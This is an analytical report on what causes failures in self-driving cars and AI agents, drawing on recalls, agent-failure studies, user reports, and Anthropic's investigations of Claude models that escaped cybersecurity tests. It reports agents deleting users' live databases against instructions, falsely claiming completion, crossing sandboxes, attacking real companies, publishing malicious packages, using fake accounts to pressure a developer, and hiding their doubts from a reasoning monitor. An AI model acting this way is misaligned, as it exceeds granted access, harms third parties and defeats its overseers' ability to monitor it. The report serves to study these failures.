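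Little detail is available about the police officer's case. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that a Waymo followed an officer's directions at a junction, something then briefly blocked its view of the officer, and a collision followed. People remember an instruction after losing sight of the person who gave it, so the table lists this case as a model defect. However, nobody outside Waymo can rule out a missing rule about how long such an instruction lasts.

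### Traffic lights without power

On 20 December 2025, a large power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights across much of the city, and Waymo cars stopped at junctions and blocked streets. Waymo said it had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and that they had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the cars sometimes sent requests to remote staff to confirm a decision, and so many requests arrived at once that staff could not keep up.

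Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when it ran far fewer cars, and the procedure was designed for requests that arrived a few at a time. If staff can answer 20 requests a minute and the cars send 30, the backlog grows by ten a minute, and after half an hour a car that asks for help has to wait 15 minutes. This can happen even if every car drives as well as it did the day before, and testing the cars one by one would never reveal the problem. This is an environment failure, along with a missing requirement for what a car should do when no answer comes. Waymo responded by revising the checks and giving its cars information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively.

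One could also argue that the model's lack of confidence was a defect all along, because a competent driver would not need to ask remote staff. On this view, the staff had been compensating for the defect.

### When the repair did not end the problem

A software change leaves much of a car's environment as it was, so what happens next is evidence about the cause of a failure. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) covers Waymo cars that stopped for a school bus and then set off again while its red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out. Waymo had long included features that keep its cars from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. These features did not cause the problem until a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted the intentions of other road users. After that release, the cars sometimes moved because the software determined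 that they were in the bus's way.

The old feature had been harmless with the old predictions, so the failure required the change in prediction. Waymo responded by changing the software so that it no longer ranked "do not obstruct" above "stay stopped for a school bus". If that worked, the failure also required the ranking, and the incident involved both a specification failure and a model defect. This is about as close as the road evidence comes to a test that changes one thing at a time, although the update also included other improvements around school buses.

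The repair may not have worked. NHTSA opened an inquiry into it on 6 November 2026 because most of the reported incidents had occurred after 17 November 2025, when Waymo said every car had the new software. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that 2,895 vehicles are under review.

That majority is weaker evidence than it seems. The faulty release was in broad use for about two months before the repair was complete, and almost 12 months passed between the repair and the inquiry. Even if the repair had cut the monthly number of incidents by 80%, most incidents would still have come after it, because 12 months at a fifth of the old rate produce more incidents than two months at the full rate. Still, if cars pass a bus after the priorities have changed, either the change was incomplete or the cars are passing for some other reason.

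The freeway cases are more informative because Waymo made several kinds of repair. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six events in April 2026 in which cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved its handling of information about closures, which is a repair to the environment. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. Waymo said the cars had failed to recognise the zone, given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. In June it updated the software to recognise construction zones better, reorder the priorities and slow the car when it might be in such a zone. InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis* notes that no injuries or deaths were reported.

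Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight incidents of Waymo cars entering closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo released another update on 6 November to reduce its cars' exposure to closed lanes, but three days later three cars drove into lanes marked closed by cones, according to Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*. California then barred Waymo from its freeways, and Waymo stopped freeway trips nationwide.

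By then Waymo had supplied better information about closures and changed the priorities, but the failures continued. Wilkins quotes the defect as "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes. The most likely remaining cause is that the software could not reliably recognise cones and closures, which are an ordinary part of motorway driving. The table therefore records the autumn incidents as a model defect and the spring ones as having both kinds of cause. Someone who thinks the earlier priorities were also learned from data would call both sets model defects.

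### Counting the cases

The Uber, Cruise and Tesla crashes bring the total to 12 cases. Three required only a specification or environment failure (the Tesla crash, the flooded road and the power cut). Another three required only a model defect (the gates, the autumn lane closures and the hidden police officer). The other six, including the Uber and Cruise crashes, required both.

Specification or environment failures therefore contributed to nine of the 12 cases (75%), and model defects also contributed to nine. If each case were assigned only one cause, the share attributed to specification and environment could range from 25% to 75%, depending on the coder. Disengagement reports, where companies mostly blamed the vehicle's own system, could not show this overlap.

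Several of these judgements could reasonably be different. If the car is held to the standard of a careful human driver, continuing at the edge of a flood is also a model defect, and the number of model defects rises to ten. If part of what the table calls the model is handwritten code, some of those defects are ordinary programming errors, and the number falls. The two least certain entries, the officer and the gates, are based on a sentence or two from Waymo.

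The sample is small, and severity played a large part in its selection. Two of the three crash investigations concern deaths and the third a serious injury, and regulators or the company singled out the Waymo cases as safety defects. Nine of the 12 cases come from one company, and even if all 12 had been drawn at random, the 95% confidence interval around a 75% share would run from about 47% to 91%. The sample also omits cases that nobody has explained yet, such as that of a Waymo that hit a child near a school in Santa Monica in January, causing minor injuries, after the child ran out from behind a double-parked car. NHTSA (2026) is still investigating that crash.

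Each of the three most serious cases had a specification or environment failure among its causes, and two also had a model defect. People also played a larger part than these three categories suggest. In Tempe and Delray Beach, the person who was supposed to catch the car's mistakes was not watching the road. Waymo's driverless cars have nobody in the driver's seat, so better rules or a better model must prevent similar mistakes, or a remote worker must have time to catch them.

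Waymo says its robotaxis are involved in 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, according to Rivers. By that figure, the failures above come from a fleet with a low rate of serious crashes, and they can't by themselves show how dangerous its driving is.

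## What studies of failed AI agent tasks show

Regulators and crash investigators had to infer many causes from what companies chose to disclose. Researchers who test AI agents have a complete trace of each test run, and they can study hundreds of failures instead of a dozen.

Many of the failures attributed to specifications or planning, which seem to be the majority in some of the resulting figures, are model defects as defined here. But the tests exclude most of the vague instructions and broken tools that agents meet in ordinary use, so these studies can't show how often such problems cause failures outside the laboratory.

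### How researchers label a trace

Most teams develop their categories by reading a batch of failed traces, noting what went wrong in each, and grouping the notes into failure modes, which are recurring types of failure. They write a definition for each one. Two or more people then label more traces independently and revise the definitions until their labels mostly agree. Reading is slow because one trace can run to tens of thousands of tokens (words or parts of words), so teams often have a language model label the remaining traces and compare a sample of its labels with human ones.

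A single label for a whole task can hide why it failed. *Aegis* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "incorrect information retrieval", which could mean that the agent misread a tool's reply, never fetched the data or misunderstood the task. The paper therefore splits each task into subtasks, such as finding a customer's booking and judging whether the airline's rules allow a change, and labels the first subtask that fails. It ignores mistakes that the agent corrects before they affect the result. *Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) also discounts early mistakes, because capable agents can often repair them, and labels the failure that best explains the outcome.

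Bi and colleagues also tested how well language models find the cause of a failure. They took runs in which an agent had succeeded and inserted a fault that made the task fail, so they knew the cause in advance. GPT-5.1, the best of the models they tried without special aids, attributed only 18% of failures correctly. Their own tool, which turns a trace into a graph of linked steps and checks it for each failure mode separately, scored between 28% and 54% on the traces with inserted faults. Any count that relies on an unaided language model to identify causes could therefore be badly wrong.

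### A group of failures with three names

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) lists 14 failure modes, and several later studies borrow from it. The paper covers systems in which AI agents take roles such as programmer and tester and pass work to one another. The list came from a close reading of 150 traces, and the expert coders' agreement reached a kappa of 0.88. A language model then applied the list to more traces, bringing the total to 1,642 from seven systems. Its agreement with the human coders was 0.77. That is much better than the 18% above, but recognising that an agent repeated itself is easier than deciding which mistake made the task fail.

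The modes fall into three groups. Misalignment between agents, such as one agent ignoring what another had said, accounted for 32.3% of the labels, and failures to check the work accounted for 23.5%. The largest group, with 44.2%, was called "specification and system design failures" in an early abstract, "specification issues" in a later version, and "system design issues" in the published abstract. Readers who know only the "specification issues" label could easily conclude that bad specifications cause 44% of agent failures.

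The table shows what the group contains, with the nearest kind of cause in the terms used here.

| Failure mode | Share of all labels | Nearest kind of cause |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating steps | 15.7% | Model defect, or a fault in the harness |
| Not recognising when to stop | 12.4% | Missing stopping rule, or model defect |
| Disobeying the task's instructions | 11.8% | Model defect |
| Losing the conversation's history | 2.8% | Fault in the harness, or model defect |
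| Disobeying the agent's assigned role | 1.5% | Model defect |

An agent that disobeys an instruction must have been given one, and if that instruction was clear, ignoring it is a model defect, whatever the group is called. Moving the two kinds of disobedience out of the group reduces its share from 44.2% to 30.9%.

Repetition is harder to assign. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that two failures in this list, repeating steps and losing history, arise only when agents share one process, not when each agent keeps its own context. That suggests a fault in how people built the system. But researchers have also seen agents working alone repeat the same tool calls, so the model probably contributes. If all the repetition counted as a model defect, the group's share would fall to 15.2%.

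The other two groups could also contain specification failures. For example, 6.8% of the labels are for agents that should have asked for clarification but did not, which implies that something was unclear. Adding these to the 30.9% gives 37.7%. If every failure to check the work also counted as a missing requirement, because the designers should have demanded a check, the total would reach 61%. The same labels are therefore compatible with specification and environment failures being a small minority or a clear majority.

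Cemri and colleagues also modified one of the systems, ChatDev, which simulates a small software company. It originally completed 25.0% of its programming tasks. Clearer prompts about each agent's role raised this to 34.4%, and a new structure for passing work between the agents raised it to 40.6%. Most tasks still failed after either change. The model stayed the same, so if the improvement was real, the system's design must have contributed to some failures. But the percentages match 8, 11 and 13 successes in 32 tasks, and if the test was that small, luck could account for much of the difference.

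The reverse comparison kept the design the same and changed the model. One model produced 63 failures in the "system design" group and another produced 38, or 40% fewer. If these failures came from the design alone, changing the model should have made little difference. Many of them probably resulted from the design and the model together, like the crashes that required both a missing rule and a misreading of the road.

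### Requirements that agents overlooked

A study of agents that write whole programs has a similar labelling problem. *Benchmarking and Studying the LLM-based Agent System in End-to-End Software Development* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2025) used 50 recent open-source projects. For each project, a language model drafted a document listing the software's required features, and people corrected it. Agents using two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 tried to write the software from this document alone. The best combination of agent and model implemented 53.5% of the requirements.

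Zeng and colleagues sampled 1,000 unfulfilled requirements from the runs with the stronger model to find out why the agents had missed them. They used a language model to generate a suggested cause for each, and people corrected the suggestions.

| Where the failure arose | Share of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Planning: requirement overlooked | 27.9% |
| Planning: requirement misread or oversimplified | 22.2% |
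| Planning: flawed architecture | 5.6% |
| Execution: another feature that this one needed had failed | 21.0% |
| Execution: only the simplest case handled | 12.5% |
| Execution: task too hard technically | 3.2% |
| Execution: information or plans forgotten | 1.9% |
| Checking: inadequate tests | 5.7% |

Planning accounts for 55.8% of failures in total. Zeng and colleagues conclude that the main weakness is in planning and comprehension, and that the model's insufficient core ability caused only 5.6% of failures. That figure may be a mistake, since 5.6% is the share for flawed architecture, while technical difficulty accounts for 3.2%. In either case, "core ability" here means solving hard technical problems, but reading a document and noticing everything in it is also an ability of the model.

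These results do not support the claim that specification failures dominate. The overlooked requirements were in the document, which human reviewers had checked. If a programmer left out features, and more than a quarter of those omissions came from overlooking written requirements, people would blame the programmer rather than the client. Some of the misreadings could reflect ambiguous wording that the reviewers did not notice. Even if all of them did, specification failures would account for only about 22% of the sample.

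The harness also affected the outcome. With the stronger Gemini model, one agent working alone implemented 43% of the requirements, and a developer agent followed by a tester agent implemented 53.5%. When a designer agent first wrote a plan, the figure fell to 33%. The developer agent had both the plan and the original requirements, but Zeng and colleagues suspect that it treated the plan as authoritative and copied its errors. If so, the plan was a faulty specification that one agent wrote for another. A careful developer would have checked the plan against the requirements, so these failures also seem to have joint causes. A count based only on the original requirements would miss the workflow's contribution.

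### Changing the surroundings instead of the agent

Song and colleagues tested the environment's contribution more directly. They collected 142 agent failures on tasks from five existing tests, which covered airline bookings, shop orders, computer files, customer records and medical records. The agents ran on three OpenAI models (GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and o3). Then they changed how the tools behaved, without changing the models, their prompts or the tasks.

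In one medical task, agents had to retrieve a patient's full history, but the tool returned only some of the records by default, and the agents often did not realise that more existed. The revised tool reported how many records there were and how many it had returned. In the file tasks, agents lost track of which folder they were in, so the revised command confirmed the new folder and listed its contents. Other tools returned sorted lists, blocked changes that the airline's rules prohibited, or fetched data that the agent would probably need next.

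The changes raised the average success rate on the five kinds of task by between 6.7 and 12.5 percentage points. The detailed results for GPT-4.1 cover the 150 tasks that Song and colleagues used to design the changes. The agent failed 53 of them before the changes and 32 afterwards, 40% fewer.

| Kind of failure, GPT-4.1 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Did not find the necessary information | 13 | 2 |
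| Lost track of its position | 3 | 1 |
| Broke a rule or wrongly applied one | 4 | 4 |
| Processed a tool's output wrongly | 14 | 6 |
| Did not follow the user's instructions | 7 | 11 |
| Ran out of turns or tokens | 12 | 8 |

The environment contributed to a substantial minority of these failures, judging by the test of changing one thing. The 40% is probably too high for new tasks, because Song and colleagues designed the changes after reading these failures. Across the three models, success rose by 11.8 points on the tasks they had analysed and by 7.0 on tasks they had set aside. The smaller figure is fairer because someone designing real tools would not know in advance which tasks would fail.

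The incomplete medical records are a good example of an environment failure. A tool that silently leaves out records would mislead many people too, and after the change all ten failures of this kind in the medical tasks disappeared. The failures avoided by sorting lists are less clearly the environment's fault. Agents sometimes failed to find the cheapest item or the average time, although the model got the answer right when Song and colleagues gave it only the relevant figures. They attribute the errors to the other material crowding the agent's context. Sorting the list in advance avoids the problem but does not show that the original tool was at fault. Similarly, spacecraft engineers dealt with the damaged solar panel by changing the software.

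Instruction-following failures, for which Song and colleagues had no remedy, rose from 7 to 11 because agents that got past an earlier obstacle went on to ignore an instruction. Labels that record only the first failure therefore undercount later ones, and model defects can make up a larger share of the remaining failures as the environment improves.

### Whether newer models change the picture

The models in these studies are now old. Cemri and colleagues used models such as GPT-4, Claude 3 and Qwen2.5, and the Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4.1 families have since had several successors. The failure rates of these older models are a poor guide to current agents, though the kinds of failure may have changed less.

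In *Think Locally, Explain Globally*, Jha, Arora and colleagues (2026) tested agents using models up to Gemini 3 Flash on finding the causes of faults in computer networks and services. The agents could query logs, measurements and a map of the dependencies between services. In many failures, the evidence was available but the agent never fetched it, often because it did not follow the dependencies from the failing service to the one that caused the fault. Agents rarely ignored evidence they had fetched.

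Gemini 3 Flash found the right cause in at least one run for 89% of the scenarios, but in a majority of runs for only 74%. This gap of about 14 points was smaller than the older Gemini 2.5 Pro's 32 points, so the newer model was more consistent. Jha and colleagues also changed the order in which agents examined the services, without giving them new information, and consistent success improved by between 14% and 70%, depending on the model. They interpret this as a failure of the agent's architecture and built a harness in which an ordinary program directs the search, which worked much better. Still, an engineer who could have queried the next service but didn't would have made a mistake, so these failures also count as model defects by the second standard.

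Roig (2025), in *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?*, manually read 900 traces from three open-weight models and found four recurring patterns of failure. Agents guessed the layout of a database instead of looking it up, replaced missing items with plausible alternatives, let irrelevant data mislead them, and broke down during longer tasks, for example by producing malformed tool calls. These are mostly model defects, because the agents had tools that would have given them the right information.

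One of Roig's tasks shows how a better agent can make up for an incomplete instruction. It tells the agent to create two files in a folder, without mentioning that the folder does not exist. An agent can check for the folder, create it in advance, or read the error message and try again. It fails only if it does none of these, and both the omission and the agent's reaction then contribute to the failure. Roig also attributes DeepSeek V3.1's high score to extra training, since the earlier V3 had the same architecture and scored lower. Roig works for Kamiwaza AI, whose test this is, so the ranking of models needs independent confirmation.

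Agents have since improved a lot on tasks with clear instructions. *SLR-Eval* (Hamblin, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which agents repair real faults in open-source software, rose from 4.4% to 79.2% by December 2025 and to 97% by September 2026. An agent that repairs almost every well-described fault can't often be overlooking what the description says, at least on tasks of that size. Failures like those Zeng and colleagues counted have probably become rarer, which would increase the share of the remaining failures that come from the instructions.

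### What the tests leave out

These studies were unlikely to find many specification failures, because test builders try to remove them. Hamblin and colleagues note that SWE-bench Verified excludes tasks with incomplete descriptions. They also looked at 26 programming tests that AI companies used when they released 39 leading models between October 2025 and October 2026. In 24 of the tests, the agent received a specification assumed to be correct and complete.

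Test builders also screen out faulty environments. Zeng and colleagues kept only software projects that they could run in a sealed-off test computer and whose own tests passed. Song and colleagues checked that an agent could finish every task within the limits on turns and tokens. These precautions are sensible, since a test with impossible tasks measures nothing useful, but they remove cases like the accounting firm's dead backup before anyone counts the failures. Even if model defects caused 80% of failures in such a test, they could cause a much smaller share in offices where people write hurried instructions and passwords expire.

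Hamblin and colleagues built a test that examines the specification instead, using 58 design proposals from large software projects, including Linux, Kubernetes and the programming languages Rust and Python. Before programmers write code for a major change, other experts on the project review the proposal in public. Each review drew an average of 94 comments from 15 people. The researchers turned the problems reviewers found and the changes they agreed on into 1,726 yes-or-no criteria. They then gave 23 agents the first draft of each proposal and the code as it stood at the time, and three language models judged how many criteria the agents met.

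Omissions made up 58.0% of the deficiencies. The agents noticed omissions less often than ambiguities, inconsistencies or ineffective designs, and on average met only 22.8% of the criteria about omissions. These were recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. The best, Claude Opus 5.5 at its highest effort setting, scored 0.447 overall, where 1 would mean matching the experts' collective judgement. All the agents missed the same 35.6% of the criteria.

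One draft proposal was for Kubernetes, which assigns programs to the computers in a data centre. Some AI training jobs can make progress only when all their parts are running at once. The proposal was meant to start those parts together, but it let Kubernetes reserve chips for one part at a time. If two jobs each needed four chips and the data centre had only four, each job could reserve two and wait for the others, and neither would start. An agent that followed the proposal exactly would have built software that could get stuck in this way. The software would have passed a test that checked only whether the code followed the proposal.

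This is strong evidence that experienced people leave important things out of specifications, and that current agents often fail to notice. It is weaker evidence about incidents, because the proposals were first drafts and the reviewers caught the problems. Hamblin and colleagues also chose proposals that had attracted substantial discussion, and these probably had more problems than most. The agents got no credit for any valid problems they found that the human reviewers had missed.

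An agent's failure to notice an omission is not always a model defect either. The comparison group was about 15 specialists, and no single careful engineer would have noticed everything they did. If the standard for "competent and careful" is one good engineer, the agents' results look less like defects.

### Failures that users report

Users of deployed agents write their own instructions and work on their own systems, so their reports include cases missing from the tests. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) draws on 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, written between January 2025 and June 2026. A language model identified 4,367 posts that described at least one failure, and these posts contained 6,623 instances of failure in total. Mittal and colleagues sorted the instances into 23 categories, including exceeding the scope of a request, taking a consequential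 action without approval and falsely claiming to have finished.

The study examined how agents carry out work that people entrust to them, and it defined a failure as a departure from what the user expected. It therefore excluded pure limits of ability, such as failing to solve a programming problem, and problems with the service itself, such as outages and delays. The first exclusion removes many model defects and the second removes many environment failures, so the 6,623 instances are not a breakdown of everything that goes wrong with agents.

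The categories also combine causes. If a user asks an agent to fix one function and it rewrites the whole file, the cause depends partly on whether the user had told it to leave the rest alone. Mittal and colleagues regard some vagueness as unavoidable, because people give agents brief, high-level instructions and leave them to decide how to do the work. False claims of success are easier to classify, because users shouldn't have to specify that a report must be true.

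Mittal and colleagues used Reddit posts to identify kinds of failure and asked 73 experienced users how common each kind was. They relied on users for frequency because Reddit posts over-represent programmers and frustrating experiences, and the language model missed roughly a third of the failures in a sample that people had checked. Agents that kept running without making progress were among the most frequent failures. Exposure of sensitive information was the kind that the fewest participants had encountered.

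The participants also considered the most severe failures the hardest to notice. If they are right, any collection of users' complaints will miss many of the worst cases. Studies of failed tasks also miss such cases because they start with runs that a test marked as failures. An earlier study that Mittal and colleagues cite found that users often regretted delegating a task when the agent had exceeded its authority, even if they rated the result as successful. The accounting firm's agent, which freed 300 gigabytes as requested, might well have passed a test that measured only disk space.

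### Agents that deleted their users' data

A few users have described damaging failures in enough detail to examine the causes. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an app with an agent from Replit, which hosts both the agent and the apps people make with it. By Lemkin's account, he had declared a code freeze and repeatedly told the agent to change nothing without permission. The agent still ran a command that erased the app's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. It then told him that he could not undo the deletion, but he recovered the data with Replit's rollback feature.

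The instruction was clear, so the deletion was a model defect even by the stricter standard. But the agent also had permission to alter the live database, and only an instruction in the conversation told it not to. A harness that blocked such commands during a freeze would have prevented the loss whatever the agent did, so the missing limit was a specification failure that contributed to the loss. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would separate development databases from live ones and add a mode for planning without changing code. These changes address the harness, so anyone classifying the incident by its repairs would record a specification failure and miss the agent's disobedience.

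Early in 2026, Alexey Grigorev lost the database of DataTalks.Club, an online course site, while using Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to set up another website in the same Amazon cloud account. The agent worked through Terraform, a tool that creates and removes cloud services according to a file recording what already exists. By Grigorev's account, that file was on an old computer, so Terraform created duplicates of existing services. Grigorev asked the agent to remove the duplicates and later gave it the old file, which listed the live course site. The agent began using that file and ran the command that destroys everything listed in it.

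The command deleted two and a half years of students' work along with the automatic backups. Amazon's support staff found another copy and restored the data about a day later. Grigorev accepted much of the blame for relying too heavily on the agent and decided to review Terraform's plans and run destructive commands personally.

This incident involved all three kinds of cause. Because of the missing file, Terraform's record did not match the real account, which was an environment failure. No rule stopped the agent from destroying live services, which was a specification failure. The agent's decision was a model defect, because a careful engineer removing duplicates would have checked what else was on the list. Unlike the agents that have broken into outside systems, neither of these agents needed to exceed the access its user had given it. Their users had allowed them to delete things, and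 in each case either a firm limit on that permission or a more careful agent would have prevented the loss.

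## Two laboratory investigations of agents that broke into real systems

Lemkin and Grigorev could describe what their agents had done, but neither could rerun the agent from the same point with one thing changed. AI companies can, because they keep the full trace of a test and the model that produced it. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each investigated how their own agents broke into outside organisations' systems during security tests. In both cases the test environment was faulty and the models behaved badly in it. Anthropic at first mostly blamed the environment, but changed its assessment after rerunning the models.

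### Anthropic's first account

Before releasing a model, AI developers test how well it can hack so that they know what safeguards it needs. Many of these tests are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model must break into a target computer and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026, describes three incidents in which a Claude model reached the internet during such an exercise and gained access to a real organisation's systems. The company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six of this kind, four of them against the same organisation.

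The prompts described the models' environment as a simulation with no internet access. But a misconfiguration had left Irregular's test environment connected to the internet, and neither Irregular nor its partner Anthropic knew. The prompts also did not specify which systems the models were allowed to attack.

Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest of the three models, was looking for a fictional company when it found a real one with almost the same name. It recognised that the company was real but attacked it anyway, assuming it was part of the exercise. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. In the third case, the test environment automatically shut down an internal research model's target. The model looked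 for the target elsewhere, broke into an unrelated company's systems, and stopped when it realised that the company was real.

Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". It argued that such tests often include realistic details, so a model could not tell from a realistic target alone that it had left the simulation. It also thought the models would probably not have gone onto the internet if the prompt had explained which systems were in scope. In this report's terms, the incidents combined an environment failure with a specification failure. Anthropic did criticise how far Mythos 5 had gone to publish its package.

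### Why the company changed its assessment

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (9 September 2026) reported two faults in the models themselves. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively, in ways that justify what it is doing. The other was recklessness, a readiness to keep pursuing the task even when this could cause harm.

Anthropic said its July claim about what the models believed was too strong because it had relied on what they wrote. Mythos 5's visible reasoning repeatedly called the internet a simulation, so an investigator who took it at face value would record an honest mistake. One of Anthropic's automated monitors made much the same error, flagging about 1% of the model's actions when it could read the reasoning but about 50% when it could see only the instructions, the actions and their results. The studies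 of failed agent tasks described earlier often used a language model to label the causes, so their counts could be affected by the same weakness.

The company had also found a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own target. The model tried to abandon the task, but a fault in the harness stopped the command from working. It tried to quit seven more times, and meanwhile broke into a third party's computer. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no other incidents as severe as these four.

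### The same evidence without its context

Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5 could recognise the real internet. It showed fresh copies of the model each tool output from the incident, one at a time and without the rest of the transcript, and asked whether the output came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be real. During the incident, the model had clearly described only about 1% as real, treated 72% as part of the simulation, and not addressed the question for the other 27%.

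This comparison probably exaggerates the bias. The copies had not read the prompt that ruled out internet access, and they had to answer a question that the original model could ignore. A model that trusts its instructions should also need more evidence to decide that they are wrong. If it begins 99% sure that the internet is simulated, and each realistic output is five times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation, the probability that the internet is real is 20% after two such outputs, 56% after three, and over 99% after six.

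That calculation treats the outputs as independent, but they aren't, because a good simulation would make all of them look real. It still shows why the prompt could excuse some early mistakes but not a conclusion that lasted for more than 1,800 actions. Some of those actions should also have raised doubts. For example, a search for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number is unlikely to be part of any exercise.

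The comparison is fairer for the internal research model, because for a time it was deliberately testing whether the internet was real. It interpreted 31% of the evidence from that period as pointing to the real internet, while a fresh copy interpreted 66% that way. When Anthropic replayed the same period, the model wrongly concluded that it was in a simulation in 75% of the replays, so the original error was not a chance result.

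Anthropic paused the Mythos 5 transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it had decided to publish the package, it acknowledged in about 88% of its answers that its actions might do so. By the time it published, it almost never did. At one point the model put the chance that its target was real at 5%, and when asked why it was going ahead, it lowered the figure to 2% or less. Even if 5% was an honest estimate, a careful agent would not publish malicious software with a one-in-20 chance of harming strangers, so the charge of recklessness doesn't depend on settling what the model believed.

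Anthropic also examined the models' internal activity for signs of doubt that the models had not written down. It found some, but considers this evidence weak because the tools used to interpret internal activity can produce false explanations.

### Reruns with edited transcripts

The most direct evidence about causes comes from counterfactual reruns. Anthropic cut a transcript at a chosen point, changed what the model had just read or written, and let the model continue many times. A second model then judged the first model's actions. The table gives the main results.

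| Model | Change to the transcript | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Stronger signs that the internet was real, just before it committed to its plan | About 45% went ahead, as without the change |
| Mythos 5 | A line stating outright that the system was live on the public internet | 0% went ahead by the original route |
| Mythos 5 | A reminder of the scope immediately before the next step | 90% stopped, against 0% without it |
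| Mythos 5 | The same reminder three turns earlier | 40% stopped |
| Internal research model | None, starting where it had originally stopped | 5.5% stopped within ten actions |
| Internal research model | Company's details made to look fictitious | 0% stopped |
| Internal research model | A statement in its own reasoning that the company was real | 100% stopped |
| Internal research model | Permission to end the task if the environment had failed | 100% gave up within four turns of losing the target |
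| Opus 4.7 | None | 69% acted on the real company's site |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing a long-established business | 67% acted on it |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice on the site that access was not permitted | 23% acted on it, almost all only reading |
| Opus 4.7 | A forceful note to the model prohibiting access | 0% acted on it |

The missing instructions mattered. A note prohibiting access lowered the risk from Opus 4.7 by 69 percentage points, and permission to give up would probably have ended the internal model's run before it attacked anyone. Someone could reasonably have written both instructions beforehand.

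The same reruns also reveal model defects. When given stronger signs that the internet was real, Mythos 5 said so in about 88% of continuations, up from about 11%, but it went ahead just as often. Its response to the reminder faded within three turns. A scope limit at the top of the prompt might therefore have restrained it less than Anthropic suggested in July, although a model that reads the limit at the start may never begin the attack. In its reasoning, Opus 4.7 questioned whether it had permission in only 1.5% of reruns, yet when Anthropic asked who had granted permission, the model always conceded that nobody had.

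These rates come from artificial conditions. The model resumed in the middle of a transcript that often already contained harmful actions, and in the longer reruns another model simulated the tool outputs. Comparisons between edits are more reliable than any single rate.

In July, Anthropic said it was encouraging that its most recent model had stopped without prompting. The 5.5% also undermines that assessment. On most reruns from the same point, the model kept attacking for at least ten more actions. A single run can make a model's character look better or worse than it is.

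### Replacing the model

Anthropic also gave other models the unchanged transcripts up to the point just before the harmful step. The table shows how often each model declined to take it.

| Transcript | Model that produced it | Opus 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 23% | 100% | 85% |
| Internal research model | About 0% | About 0% | 75% |
| Opus 4.7 | 17% | About 48% | 82% |

On the Mythos 5 transcript, the two newer models usually refused where the original went ahead, so the model was a contributing cause. The results on the internal model's transcript are less clear. Opus 5 did no better than the model it replaced, while the older Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 declined about 85% of the time, so newer models did not always behave better.

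To see complete runs, Anthropic built simulated capture-the-flag tasks whose only solution lay outside the stated scope. It counted severely harmful actions, such as deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's system. Mythos 5 took at least one such action in 82% of 150 runs. The rate was 33% for Mythos 5.1, 31% for Opus 5, 22% for the older Opus 4.7, and 12% for Sonnet 5, the lowest. Because these tasks did state a scope, the omission in the original prompts can't fully explain what Mythos 5 did.

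In related tests, the models worked on ordinary programming and data tasks that they could finish only by probing or crossing the boundary of their sandbox, the sealed environment they worked in. Mythos 5 tried to cross it in 59% of runs, Sonnet 4.6 in 70%, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. The behaviour was therefore not limited to hacking tests or to one model.

In the capture-the-flag replication, the newer models acted harmfully only after stating that the environment was simulated, which it was. An automated tester was also trying to provoke bad behaviour, so the rates are probably higher than in ordinary tests. It is unclear how far the improvement would carry over to a real system. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), in a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models,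 Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. Both organisations found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they had tested, but they disagree about whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they detect that they are being tested. If the second explanation is right, replacing the model would have prevented less harm than the replication suggests.

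The findings described so far are Anthropic's own. The company has published the Mythos 5 transcript and signed an agreement for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, to investigate all four incidents over an initial eight weeks, which can be extended. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) also reviewed part of Anthropic's August risk report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, but they worked only from that report and did not check the reruns.

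### Training, and the open connection

Anthropic could not trace the biased reasoning in Mythos 5 to a single origin. In about 0.025% of training episodes, the model had excused reckless or dishonest acts by saying, correctly, that a website or application was simulated. Some of these tasks had flaws that made the intended solution unavailable, and the model had responded by guessing passwords or inventing data. But this conduct became less common as training went on, so Anthropic doubts that the rewards consistently encouraged it.

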